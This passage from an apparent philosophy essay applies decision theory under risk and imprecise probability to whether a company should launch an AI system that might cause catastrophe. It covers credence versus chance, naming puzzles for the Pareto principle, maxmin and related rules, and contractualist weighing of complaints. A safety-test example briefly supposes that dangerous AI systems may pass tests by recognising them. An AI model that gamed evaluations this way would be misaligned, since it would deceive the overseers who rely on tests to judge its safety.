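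Steuwer cites the principle in a note, and he cannot easily avoid this use of it, because he rejects any standard of right and wrong based on facts that agents could not use in deciding. He also accepts that we often don't know whether a vaccine's side effects come from genes or random mutations, and says that information about which is more likely should influence what we do. Objective chance therefore cannot replace evidential probability in judging a launch. Part of the evidence is about the chance, and until someone discovers the chance, a person's prospects have to be based on the evidence.

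This also makes the dispute over determinism less important for AI. Suppose Steuwer is wrong and the chance of catastrophe is either 0 or 1. A company that is 10 percent confident that the chance is 1 should still set p at 10 percent, and the person in the example still expects to gain 5 years.

The Principal Principle makes an exception for special information about the outcome, as in one of Stefánsson's examples. A vaccine will kill one child through a random process that gives every child the same small chance of death. Before anyone receives it, an oracle reveals which child will die. Judged by objective chance, that child's prospects are as good as any other's, so her complaint should be tiny. Her parents would rightly find this absurd. Stefánsson suspects that people struggle to imagine a process that is both random and predictable, but he concedes that he may have to accept a counterintuitive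 result. Although no such oracle exists, well-founded credence seems a better guide than chance to what a person can object to when the two differ.

Averaging the possible chances treats a known chance of 10 percent just like the mixture of 95 and 0.5 percent. Stefánsson's view gives a reason to doubt that they are equivalent. He considers two options for a woman named Ann, whose chance of survival depends on an event with even odds. The first option gives her a chance of either 39 or 60 percent, and the second a chance of either 30 or 70. The second has a slightly higher average, 50 percent against 49.5, but Stefánsson favours the first because the difference between 30 and 39 percent may matter more to Ann than that between 60 and 70.

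By the same reasoning, a definite 90 percent chance of surviving the launch might be better than a chance that could be either 5 or 99.5 percent. But Stefánsson also thinks that small improvements may matter more again when someone is very close to certain survival, which would count in favour of the chance that could be 99.5 percent. Without exact weights, we can't tell from his view which is better. But his view suggests that a person could reasonably care about the spread of the possible chances as well as their average.

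### One patient with two names

If we rely on credence, a person's prospects can again depend on how we describe her, a problem that objective chance largely avoids. Mahtani raised this problem in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017). In *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. One is Ms Smith, who arrived first, and the other is Ms Jones, but the doctor has no idea which is which. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. The doctor can give the full dose to whoever arrived first or split it between the two.

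| Patient | Expected well-being if the first to arrive gets the dose | Expected well-being if the doctor splits it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

Treating the first to arrive is better for both Alice and Belinda, so the ex ante Pareto principle supports it. But the same two people are also Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and treating the first to arrive is worse for Ms Jones, so the principle does not settle the choice when it is applied to them under those names.

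Steuwer would say that some descriptions are better than others. He imagines a doctor who must give two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, the same treatment. They have different diseases, and she doesn't know who has which. If she thinks of them by name, their interests seem to coincide, but she knows that whatever she does will help one at the other's expense. Steuwer concludes she should instead think of them as the patient with disease x and the patient with disease y.

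Mahtani objects that choosing the relevant descriptions is already a moral choice, whereas the Pareto principle was supposed to rest only on concern for each person's prospects. Allowing only proper names does not help, since someone can know of both George Orwell and Eric Blair without realising that they are the same man. She instead proposes a stricter principle, on which one act is better for everyone only if it is better, or at least no worse, for each person under every set of descriptions that the decision-maker knows to cover each person exactly once.

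Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, thinks this is too strict because the principle could then no longer support fair lotteries. Suppose half a dose does almost nothing, so the doctor tosses a coin for the whole dose. Both Alice and Belinda should welcome the toss. But if we call whoever will lose it "Ms Unlucky", splitting the dose would be slightly better for her, so the stricter principle no longer favours the toss. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that her version gives fewer verdicts than people might expect, but says the old version is not an option because it is incoherent.

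Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, points out that the puzzle doesn't threaten an objective version of the principle. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, likewise says that claims about chance do not depend on names in the way that claims about credence do. If Alice is Ms Smith, she has the same chance of getting the dose under either name. Steuwer could also dismiss "Ms Unlucky", because before the toss the name doesn't pick out any particular person. But the doctor doesn't know whether Alice's chance of getting the dose is 0 or 1, so she has to decide using her credences about the chances, which again depend on the names used.

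Kowalczyk also expects the puzzle to have a solution like that of a familiar puzzle in the logic of knowledge. He and Gustafsson developed one in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). They also argue there that the puzzle would do only limited damage to welfare economics and ethics even if it remained unsolved.

### When everyone would die, and when only some would

None of this affects a launch that would either kill everyone or benefit everyone, provided all have the same stakes. The doctor's puzzle arose because it mattered whether Ms Smith was Alice or Belinda. Her identity doesn't change what she stands to gain or lose from such a launch, so her expected gain is the same under any name. Mahtani shows that this holds whenever, in each possible state of the world, everyone would fare equally well.

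When the stakes differ, people's prospects can depend on how they are described, even if they share the same fate. At a p of 15 percent, a child with 70 years left expects to lose 2 years, and an older person with 5 years left expects to gain 7.75. If the two are instead described as "the one with the longer surname" and "the one with the shorter surname", and the company thinks each is equally likely to be the child, both expect to gain almost 2.9 years. Everyone's risk of death is still 15 percent, but the new descriptions hide that the launch is a bad gamble for the child.

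The problem is more serious for a catastrophe that kills only some people, which several of the published estimates include. Suppose p is 30 percent and a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, while the survivors neither gained nor lost any years. If nobody knows who would die, each named person has a 3 percent risk of death and an expected gain of

(0.7 × 10) − (0.03 × 40) = 5.8 years.

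But suppose the catastrophe would be an engineered virus, and the tenth of people who would die are those who lack a certain gene. A person described as lacking the gene has a 30 percent risk of death and expects to lose 5 years. This is Dust on a larger scale, except that the catastrophe might not happen. On Steuwer's view, these people have a complaint based on the 30 percent, even though none of them knows it. On Frick's view, they have a complaint only if it is feasible to identify them, and otherwise the launch is good for everyone. If who died instead depended on where an outbreak happened to start, neither philosopher would single anyone out, and each person's risk would still be 3 percent.

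Under Mahtani's stricter principle, even people whom the choice does not affect can change the verdict. In one of her examples, a gamble gives Martha a well-being of 9 or 0 with even odds, and the safe option gives her 4. Neil has 15 either way. The gamble gives Martha 4.5 on average, so it seems better for her and no worse for Neil. But one can also describe the two people as "Neil if the gamble succeeds and Martha if it fails" and "Martha if the gamble succeeds and Neil if it fails". The first of these people can expect 7.5 from the gamble and 9.5 from the safe option, so the principle does not favour the gamble. In the same way, a few people whom a catastrophe would not affect could prevent the principle from approving a launch that was good for everyone else.

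Learning who the victims would be can also make a decision-maker change course halfway. Kowalczyk imagines three people trapped in suitcases, two on a track in front of a runaway trolley and one on a footbridge above it. Pushing the third suitcase onto the track would save the other two. While nobody knows who is in which suitcase, pushing raises everyone's probability of survival from one third to two thirds. Someone who will sacrifice a person only when it is in everyone's interest therefore starts pushing a slow lever at noon. At one o'clock the people look out and see where they are. Continuing is no longer in everyone's interest, so she stops. The two on the track die, and the one on the bridge has been frightened for nothing.

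A government could be in a similar position if it approved a launch as good for every named person, then learned which tenth of them lacked the gene. A catastrophe that would kill everyone leaves no smaller group of victims to identify. New evidence can still turn the launch from a good gamble into a bad one, but it does so at once for everyone with the same stakes.

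## Describing a person's prospects by a range of probabilities

A company that doesn't know the chance of catastrophe can average the chances it considers possible, but only if it has a credence in each of them. The evidence about a new AI system may be too limited to support any particular credences. Supporters of imprecise probability hold that a rational person in this position can use a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The person in the running example then has a range of expected gains, and whether she should welcome the launch depends on how one should act on a range.

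### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that a marble drawn at random is red than that it is blue. Many would also rather bet that it is not red than that it is not blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that no single probability of blue can justify both choices. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should prefer red to blue only if she thinks the probability of blue is below 1/3, and "not red" to "not blue" only if she thinks it is above 1/3.

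Daniel Ellsberg published the puzzle in 1961. The choices make sense if we let the probability of blue be anything from 0 to 2/3 and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". People who choose this way show ambiguity aversion, a willingness to give something up to avoid options with unknown probabilities.

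Their choices may not be rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may well have rigged it. Some experiments also find the pattern less often than textbooks imply. The urn example therefore gives only modest support to the claim that people ought to treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones.

### Sparse evidence and sharp numbers

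The philosopher James Joyce offers a more direct argument, which begins with two coins. The first landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the second, and it could be biased either way. A person who must assign a single probability to heads will probably say 50 percent for both. Joyce thinks this misrepresents her evidence about the second coin, which is as balanced as her evidence about the first but has far less weight. He argues that she should instead have the set of all probabilities for heads that her evidence does not rule out.

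One can picture such a set as a committee whose members each have a precise probability for everything. The person believes only what all the members agree on, and when she learns something, each member updates by Bayes' rule. The committee contains more information than a list of ranges would. In Ellsberg's urn, blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but every member's probabilities for the two add up to 2/3, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning.

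With the second coin, a person can rely on the symmetry between heads and tails. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a case without any symmetry, although he ends up rejecting imprecise probabilities. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a faster brain or a better computer would not help an onlooker choose one. An AI launch is more like the stranger's bag than like either coin. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, says that someone who declines to give a number need not be confused about her own beliefs, because she may have judged that her evidence doesn't support one.

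Defenders of sharp credences can reply that they do distinguish the two coins, because one more toss would hardly change a credence of 50 percent in the first coin but could change it a lot in the second. This is a good reply about belief, but it gives a person no reason to prefer betting on the first coin if she must bet today. Those who find that preference reasonable will want something other than a single number.

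### Ranges from evidence and ranges from opinions

Evidence can leave a range of probabilities open even when it includes exact figures. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that a system has dangerous aims, which the evidence puts at 25 percent, and that its safeguards fail, which the evidence puts at 50 percent. If the two are independent, p is 12.5 percent. But p is 25 percent if every system with dangerous aims would defeat its safeguards, and zero if safeguards fail only on harmless systems. If nobody knows how the two are related, the expected outcome for the person in the running example could be anywhere from a gain of 10 years to a loss of 2.5. Anyone who picks 12.5 percent is assuming independence without evidence.

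The AI researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. More evidence often narrows a range that reflects ignorance, but asking more researchers could never narrow this one, which lists what people say. A respondent who answers 100 percent extends the range without showing that the evidence allows that probability. Levi thought a set of probabilities describes a divided group better than an average does, but it doesn't follow that the person at risk should take every answer seriously as a possibility.

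The width of a range does not show how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, the range will be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A person who hears only that p is "between 0.1 and 25 percent" cannot tell whether nobody has investigated or whether careful investigators disagree.

Permissivism is also different from the view that probabilities can be imprecise. As Elga points out, a permissivist may think that the same evidence allows an estimate of either 10 or 30 percent and still require each person to choose one. Supporters of imprecise probability think that a person need not choose.

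### Four rules for acting on a range

Suppose the evidence rules out only values of p below 0.1 percent or above 25 percent. The person's expected gain from the launch then ranges from +9.95 years to −2.5 years, while holding back has an expected gain of 0. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such choices. The table includes three of them, along with the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the worst and best cases.

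| Rule | How it treats the options | Result for the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Hold back |
| Hurwicz rule | Averages each option's lowest and highest expected values, with fixed weights | Hold back if the lowest value gets more than about 80% of the weight |
| E-admissibility | Permits every option that is best on at least one probability in the set | Either choice is permissible |
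| Maximality | Ranks one option above another only if it is better on every probability in the set | Neither ranks above the other |

For the Hurwicz rule, write w for the weight on the worst case. The launch is then worth

9.95(1 − w) − 2.5w = 9.95 − 12.45w,

which falls below zero when w is above 0.80. If success would add only 2 years, the expected gain runs from about +2 years to −8.5, and the rule rejects the launch once w exceeds 0.19. With benefits as large as Bostrom assumes, the whole range lies far below the threshold of 97 percent, so all four rules favour launching.

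The Hurwicz rule can also measure how much expected life a person would give up to avoid ambiguity. Someone who gives the worst case 60 percent of the weight values the launch at about 2.5 years. If she knew that p was 12.55 percent, the middle of the range, she would value it at 3.7 years. She would therefore give up as much as 1.2 years of expected life to replace the unknown probability with that known one.

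E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, a limited launch might add 4 years if it succeeded and kill 45 percent of people if it failed, an average loss of 18 years per person. It is better than holding back if p is below 18.2 percent, and better than the full launch if p is above 21.4 percent. Under maximality, then, neither alternative ranks above it. But E-admissibility rules it out because it is not the best of the three at any p. That seems the better verdict, since no probability would justify choosing it.

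The worst-case rule can even require an option of that sort. In Troffaes's main example, the probability of heads is between 28 and 70 percent, and one of six options is a sure gain of 2.35. The rule requires the sure gain, although some other option has a higher expected gain at every probability in the range. Even in complete ignorance, when p could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the rule forbids any launch that might lose the person even a single day.

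In the running example, maxmin recommends holding back only because holding back is assumed to be safe. If a rival is certain to launch, and the probability that its system would end in catastrophe is between 0.1 and 30 percent, the worst case for holding back is an expected loss of 5 years. The worst case for the company's own launch is an expected loss of 2.5 years, so maxmin now recommends launching.

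Bradley (2022) proves a result in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* that counts against both maxmin and pessimistic versions of the Hurwicz rule. He considers an impartial observer who judges how well prospects serve several people. The observer doesn't care which person gets which outcome, and never ranks one prospect below another if the first is at least as good in every possible state of the world. Bradley shows that an observer who meets these conditions, and a few others that look equally mild, must be neutral towards uncertainty. Anyone who wants public decisions to lean towards the worst case has to reject at least one of the conditions.

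### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection applies to permissive rules such as E-admissibility and maximality. Suppose someone's probability for rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10 to 80 percent, and she knows she is about to be offered two bets in a row. Bet A costs her $10 if it rains and pays her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B pays her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But the expected value of Bet A runs from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10, so permissive rules allow her to refuse each bet when it comes and end up with nothing. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both, and concludes that perfect rationality requires sharp probabilities.

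Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could act as if the probability were 45 percent, the midpoint of her range. But if her evidence is too vague to support exactly 45 percent, it is odd for it to require her to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. The same objection applies to the Hurwicz rule, which in the running example amounts to choosing a single probability. On another repair, refusing Bet A narrows her range to between 60 and 80 percent, so she then accepts Bet B. Elga replies that how a person bets on rain is no more evidence of rain than putting on a poncho is.

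She might instead plan to accept Bet B whenever she refuses Bet A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once Sally has refused Bet A, Bet B has the same payoffs for her as it would if Bet A had never existed. He concludes that refusing Bet B cannot be irrational in one case and rational in the other.

Someone who follows the worst-case rule can avoid refusing both bets by thinking ahead. She sees that if she accepts Bet A, she will then accept Bet B too, because together they guarantee $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, whose worst case is a loss, and get nothing. So she accepts both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) revisited his paper's treatment of a rule of this kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he has acknowledged that some imprecise rules forbid refusing both bets, as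 Chandler and others had argued. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a rational person may refuse both. They add that if his argument worked, it would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. Suppose that delaying the launch for a year would reduce the benefit of success from 10 years to 9 without providing any new information. Under maximality, a government may forbid launching now because launching now does not rank above never launching. A year later, it may permit the delayed launch because that does not rank below never launching. If the government does both, the person gets a launch that is worse for her, at every p in the range, than the one it forbade.

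The government can avoid this by comparing all three plans at the start, ruling out the pointless delay, and keeping to whichever of the other two it chooses. Sally had no reason to keep to a plan once it stopped serving her, but a government has one because other people rely on what it has announced.

### When learning widens the range

Roger White objects to how ranges of probabilities respond to new evidence, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. In his example, a friend has a fair coin and knows whether a certain claim is true, but you know nothing about the claim. He paints over the coin's markings, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your probability for heads was exactly 50 percent. Now the coin has landed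 heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads spreads to cover everything from 0 to 100 percent. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up. Philosophers call this dilation. White thinks that if you know you will lose your 50 percent whichever side lands up, you should not have had it in the first place.

The committee helps explain the result. On seeing the claim, a member who was 90 percent sure of it should become 90 percent sure of heads, and a member who was 10 percent sure of it should become 10 percent sure of heads. The members disagree about what the inscription shows, even though they agreed about the toss. The two possible results also differ, since a member who becomes more confident of heads on seeing the claim would have become less confident on seeing its denial.

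Safety tests can have the same effect if nobody knows how well they detect danger. Suppose p is known to be exactly 10 percent and a safe system passes a test 95 percent of the time. A dangerous system might pass it anywhere from 5 to 100 percent of the time, depending on how well it recognises tests.

| Test result | Range for p | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | +5 years |
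| Pass | 0.6–10.5% | +9.7 to +4.8 years |
| Fail | 0–68% | +10 to −24 years |

Either result widens the range. If the system fails the test, p could be zero, because the dangerous systems might all pass, in which case every failure is a false alarm.

A person who follows the worst-case rule would hold back after a failure and launch after a pass. Judged in advance, that policy gives her between 4.55 and 8.35 expected years, whereas launching without the test gives her 5. Because the policy's worst case is below 5, she would refuse the test under this rule, even though it is free. This cannot happen with sharp probabilities, because I. J. Good proved, roughly, that free information never makes a person worse off in expectation.

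This seems to me a worse result for maxmin than anything in Elga's bets, because a rule meant to be cautious should not recommend launching an untested system. E-admissibility and maximality at least permit the test, which would be better for her if dangerous systems pass it less than about 89 percent of the time.

### Where the range should end

Critics of imprecise probability also ask where the end points come from. Someone who cannot justify a p of 12 percent can hardly justify a range that ends at exactly 25. Maxmin favours the launch if the range ends at 19 percent and rules it out if the range ends at 21, and evidence too weak to support a single number may not support that distinction either. Replacing the range with a set of possible ranges raises the same question one level up. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that one should stop at the first level, with a single probability.

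The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is that a model of belief, like any other model, should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A model of the tides, for example, has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it won't satisfy someone whose prospects depend on whether the range ends at 19 or 21 percent.

The exact end points of the range often don't matter. To apply maxmin, one needs to know only whether the evidence excludes every p above 20 percent, and people can argue about that without agreeing on whether the range ends at 25 or 40. If the boundary is vague and the threshold falls inside the vague part, the rule gives no clear verdict. Using a single number near 20 percent would give one, but it would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

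Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that trying to avoid this problem by using a range of 0 to 100 percent whenever evidence is lacking can make learning impossible. The earlier safety test, which dangerous systems pass half the time and safe ones 95 percent of the time, illustrates her point. If the system passes, a range of 0.1 to 25 percent becomes roughly 0.05 to 15 percent. The launch is then worth at least 2.5 years at every probability in the range, and all four rules favour it. A range of 0 to 100 percent does not change, however many times the system passes, because a committee member who begins certain of catastrophe remains certain.

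### Matching confidence to the stakes

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) lets the width of the range depend on what is at stake. The higher the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may guide the choice. He represents confidence with nested sets of probabilities. The smallest set contains the probabilities that fit everything a person is inclined to believe, including her tentative judgements. The probabilities in each larger set have to fit only the judgements she holds more firmly.

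| Confidence required | Range for p | Expected gain | Verdict under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4–9% | +8 to +5.5 years | Launch |
| Moderate | 1–15% | +9.5 to +2.5 years | Launch |
| High | 0.1–25% | +9.95 to −2.5 years | Hold back |

This person may use the narrowest range when she decides whether to save for retirement, and the widest when her life is at stake. Her view of AI is the same in both decisions, but she won't risk losing 40 years of life on a judgement she was willing to rely on for her pension.

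The nested sets do not by themselves require caution. Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) develops a version in which a person has no definite preference if her confidence is too low for the stakes. In the last row of the table, she would rank neither launching nor holding back above the other.

The approach explains why one person can reasonably use different ranges, but someone still has to decide how much confidence a given stake requires. High stakes do not always favour holding back. For a person with 5 years left, the launch is worth at least 6.25 years at every probability in the widest range, so she can accept it at all three levels of confidence.

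### Who may add a probability

Much depends on who decides which probabilities belong in the set. The table shows the effect of adding one expert's figure to a range that was clearly below or clearly above the 20 percent threshold. It includes the best-case rule, which chooses the option whose highest expected value is greatest.

| Probabilities in the set | Expected gain | Maxmin | Best-case rule | E-admissibility |
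|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–15% | +9.95 to +2.5 years | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 0.1–15%, and one expert at 90% | +9.95 to −35 years | Hold back | Launch | Either |
| 25–40% | −2.5 to −10 years | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| 25–40%, and one expert at 0% | +10 to −10 years | Hold back | Launch | Either |

A single pessimist can stop the launch under maxmin, and a single optimist can secure it under the best-case rule. Under E-admissibility, either of them can change a definite verdict into one that permits both options, which is enough for a developer who wants to launch. The Hurwicz rule reduces the influence of a single expert but doesn't remove it. Without the expert whose estimate is 90 percent, the rule approves the launch at any weight. With her in the set, it rejects the launch once the worst case gets more than 22 percent of the weight. In a panel of a thousand, the same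 expert would hardly change the mean or the median.

The sets that Kurata and Nakamura study give an extreme opinion less power. Imagine a society in which everyone considers 0.1 to 15 percent plausible except one person, who accepts only 90 percent. If society could use only figures that everyone finds plausible, it would have none. An earlier rule by Danan and colleagues allows any figures between the lowest and the highest, so society could completely ignore either the pessimist or everyone else. Kurata and Nakamura take a middle position by requiring that society discard no combination of individual beliefs. Society's set must then contain at least one figure of 15 percent or more, but it need not contain 90. The pessimist can therefore stop society from claiming that p is certainly below 15 percent, but she cannot stop the launch on her own.

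Those rules assume that society owes each person's opinion consideration. If the set is supposed to reflect the evidence, an expert has to show that the evidence allows her figure before it can be included. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90 percent could point to a specific way the safeguards would probably fail, and others could check it. An expert who puts it at zero would have to rule out every route to catastrophe, which is much harder.

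Hill's approach allows a compromise in which weakly supported estimates enter only the widest sets of probabilities and so don't affect everyday decisions. But a launch that could kill everyone calls for the widest sets, so these estimates would count in the decision where people most disagree about them. If the developer chooses which estimates to include, it can keep the top of the range below 20 percent and satisfy even the most cautious of the four rules.

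## What can be justified to each person when probabilities are imprecise

One person can use a rule such as maxmin to choose when the evidence leaves her with a range of probabilities. Contractualists also have to compare her complaint with those of people who want the opposite, and if the probabilities are ranges, each complaint has a range of strengths too.

Suppose that a healthy woman would gain nothing from the launch and would lose 40 years in a catastrophe. The evidence allows any p from 0.1 to 25 percent, so her complaint against the launch is worth between 0.04 and 10 years. A man is dying of a disease that the AI system might learn to cure. A cure would give him another 30 years, and the evidence puts the chance of one at anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. His complaint against holding back is therefore worth between 0.3 and 9 years. (Without a cure he will die soon anyway, so a catastrophe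 would cost him almost nothing.)

Under contractualism, the company should choose the act that faces the weaker complaint, but the ranges for the two complaints overlap. Hers is stronger, at 10 years to his 9, if both are as strong as the evidence allows, but his is stronger, at 0.3 years to her 0.04, if both are as weak as it allows.

### When one fact drives both chances

Comparing the two complaints at the top of their ranges, or at the bottom, assumes that the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of a cure rise and fall together. They might, if both depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose that rapid progress would mean a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and a 30 percent chance of a cure, and that slow progress would mean 0.1 and 1 percent. Write f for the probability of rapid progress, which could be anything from 0 to 1. In years, her complaint is then

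40(0.001 + 0.249f) = 0.04 + 9.96f,

and his is

30(0.01 + 0.29f) = 0.3 + 8.7f.

Her complaint is stronger than his if f is above about 21 percent. Her 10 years can't be compared with his 0.3, because f would have to be 1 for her and 0 for him. With the same f for both, her complaint exceeds his by at most 1 year, and his exceeds hers by at most 0.26 years. Someone who looked only at the two ranges would think that hers might be stronger by 9.7 years, or his by almost 9.

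For this reason it is better to compare complaints using one probability function at a time from the set that represents an imprecise believer's views. Both chances then come from the same function, so the comparison never combines one function's estimate of the danger with another's estimate of the remedy's effect.

The same ranges can allow a much larger dispute. Suppose the chances depend instead on whether the developer's safety methods work. If they work, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and the chance of a cure is 30 percent. If they fail, the chances are 25 percent and 1 percent. As failure becomes more likely, her complaint gets stronger and his gets weaker, but hers is the stronger of the two only if the probability of failure is above 48 percent. Depending on that probability, her complaint could be as much as 9.7 years stronger than his, or his almost 9 years stronger than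 hers.

A comparison can also have a clear result when the ranges overlap. Suppose that both chances again depend on progress, but the cure would give the man 45 years. His complaint then ranges from 0.45 to 13.5 years. This range still overlaps with hers, but his complaint is stronger at every value of f.

Even if the cure is worth only 30 years, his complaint may be the stronger one because a dying man is worse off than a healthy woman. *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense of Others* (Rowe, 2019) describes the Competing Claims View, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she can expect to gain and on how badly off she is compared with others. If being worse off adds more than about 11 percent to the weight of his complaint, it is stronger than hers whatever the value of f.

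### Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty

If different probability functions give different people the stronger complaint, comparing complaints under each function does not settle what to do. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Rowe and Voorhoeve, 2018) develops a theory for decisions of this kind. Rowe and Voorhoeve call uncertainty severe when a decision-maker cannot give precise probabilities to all the outcomes that matter. Their opening example is the 2009 influenza pandemic, caused by a strain of H1N1 with a previously unseen combination of gene segments from human, swine and bird influenza. The British government could spend £1.2 billion, about 1 percent of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antiviral medicine and new vaccine for the whole population, or it could spend much less and keep only a limited supply.

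Jabarian (2020) sets out Rowe and Voorhoeve's view in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* before criticising it. On their view, a decision-maker should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in people's prospects and in how their lives turn out. Rowe and Voorhoeve add that severe uncertainty is itself a burden, because it lowers the value of a person's prospects. They think a decision-maker may give up something to spare people this burden, though rationality does not require it.

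In one of their cases, Ann and Bea will go blind without treatment, which would leave each with a lifetime well-being of 50. A full cure would raise this to 80. One plan gives Bea a familiar treatment that works half the time and gives Ann a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. The other plan gives each woman a treatment that works somewhere between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Under the Hurwicz rule, which Rowe and Voorhoeve use, the prospects have these values if the worst case gets 60 percent of the weight:

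| Plan | Value of Ann's prospects | Value of Bea's prospects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment for Ann, familiar one for Bea | 62 | 65 | 127 |
| Moderately uncertain treatment for each | 63.5 | 63.5 | 127 |

The totals are the same, but the first plan puts the whole burden of uncertainty on Ann, so Rowe and Voorhoeve prefer the second. Someone neutral towards uncertainty would value every prospect in the table at 65 and see no burden to share.

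Voorhoeve later applied the approach to climate change and new pandemics. *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty* (2022) concludes that this approach gives governments especially strong reasons to guard against misfortune, including misfortune that strikes a whole society.

### When one person's loss is another's gain

Caution on each person's behalf can conflict with what is best for people as a group. Suppose A gains 10 years if event E happens, and B gains 10 years if it does not. Alternatively, each can have 4 years for certain. The probability of E could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, so each person's expected gain from the gamble is between 2 and 8 years. Anyone who gives the worst case more than two thirds of the weight prefers the certain 4 years.

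| Option | If E happens | If E does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite fates | A gains 10, B gains 0 | A gains 0, B gains 10 | 10 |
| Shared fate | Both gain 10 | Both gain 0 | 20 or 0 |
| Certainty | Both gain 4 | Both gain 4 | 8 |

If A and B are both this cautious, the ex ante Pareto principle favours certainty over opposite fates. But opposite fates will produce a total of 10 years whatever happens, and certainty only 8. Somebody who wants the largest total should therefore choose opposite fates, however cautious she is, because the totals are not uncertain. So when people are cautious, even a utilitarian can have to reject the ex ante Pareto principle. In a talk based on his work with Rowe, *Egalitarianism under Ambiguity*, Voorhoeve argues that if people are averse to ambiguity, a range of views from egalitarianism to utilitarianism conflict with the principle when prospects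 are ambiguous. He thinks this helps egalitarians who already wanted to give the principle up.

An egalitarian might still choose the certain option to avoid leaving either A or B with nothing. But that reason concerns inequality, which neither A nor B was thinking about.

Comparing complaints under one probability function at a time also favours the gamble. If the probability of E is 80 percent, B expects 2 years from the gamble and has a complaint of 2 years against it, but A has a complaint of 4 years against certainty. At 50 percent, nobody has a complaint against the gamble, and each has a complaint of 1 year against certainty. The stronger complaint is against certainty at every probability from 20 to 80 percent. A and B both reject the gamble only because A worries that E is unlikely while B worries that it is likely. This resembles spurious unanimity, even though they share the same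 range of probabilities.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe a more general conflict in their survey of welfare theory. They write that one can hold ex ante and ex post criteria together under risk but not under uncertainty.

Now suppose that A and B share one fate, as they would in an extinction. One person's gain can't offset the other's loss, so the total is either 20 years or nothing. Its expected value lies between 4 and 16, so someone who cares only about the total prefers the certain 8 if she gives the worst case more than two thirds of the weight. A and B each prefer certainty for themselves above the same threshold. A cautious government and cautious citizens with the same stakes therefore agree about a launch that would either kill everyone or benefit everyone.

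Shared fate is attractive because it leaves nobody worse off than anybody else. But Jabarian notes that, on Rowe and Voorhoeve's view, uncertainty then lowers both the value of each person's prospects and the value of the outcome for the population. Opposite fates are unequal, but the overall distribution is certain, since one person will have 10 and another nothing.

### Jabarian's two draws

Jabarian objects that caution of this kind can lead a doctor to choose a worse treatment for a single patient. In the example, Ann needs two doses, and for each the doctor can choose a familiar medicine or a new one. Jabarian represents each dose as a draw from an urn. The urn for the familiar medicine holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the urn for the new one holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The doctor puts each ball back after drawing it, and Ann recovers if the two balls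 match.

Two draws from the familiar urn match half the time. If a proportion q of the balls in the unknown urn are red, two draws from it match with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This is 50 percent if q is one half and higher for every other value. With 80 red balls, for example, it is 68 percent. Using the new medicine twice is therefore at least as good as using the familiar one twice, and better unless the unknown urn is evenly divided. Jabarian thinks Rowe and Voorhoeve's theory implies that the doctor should reject this option, because both draws are uncertain.

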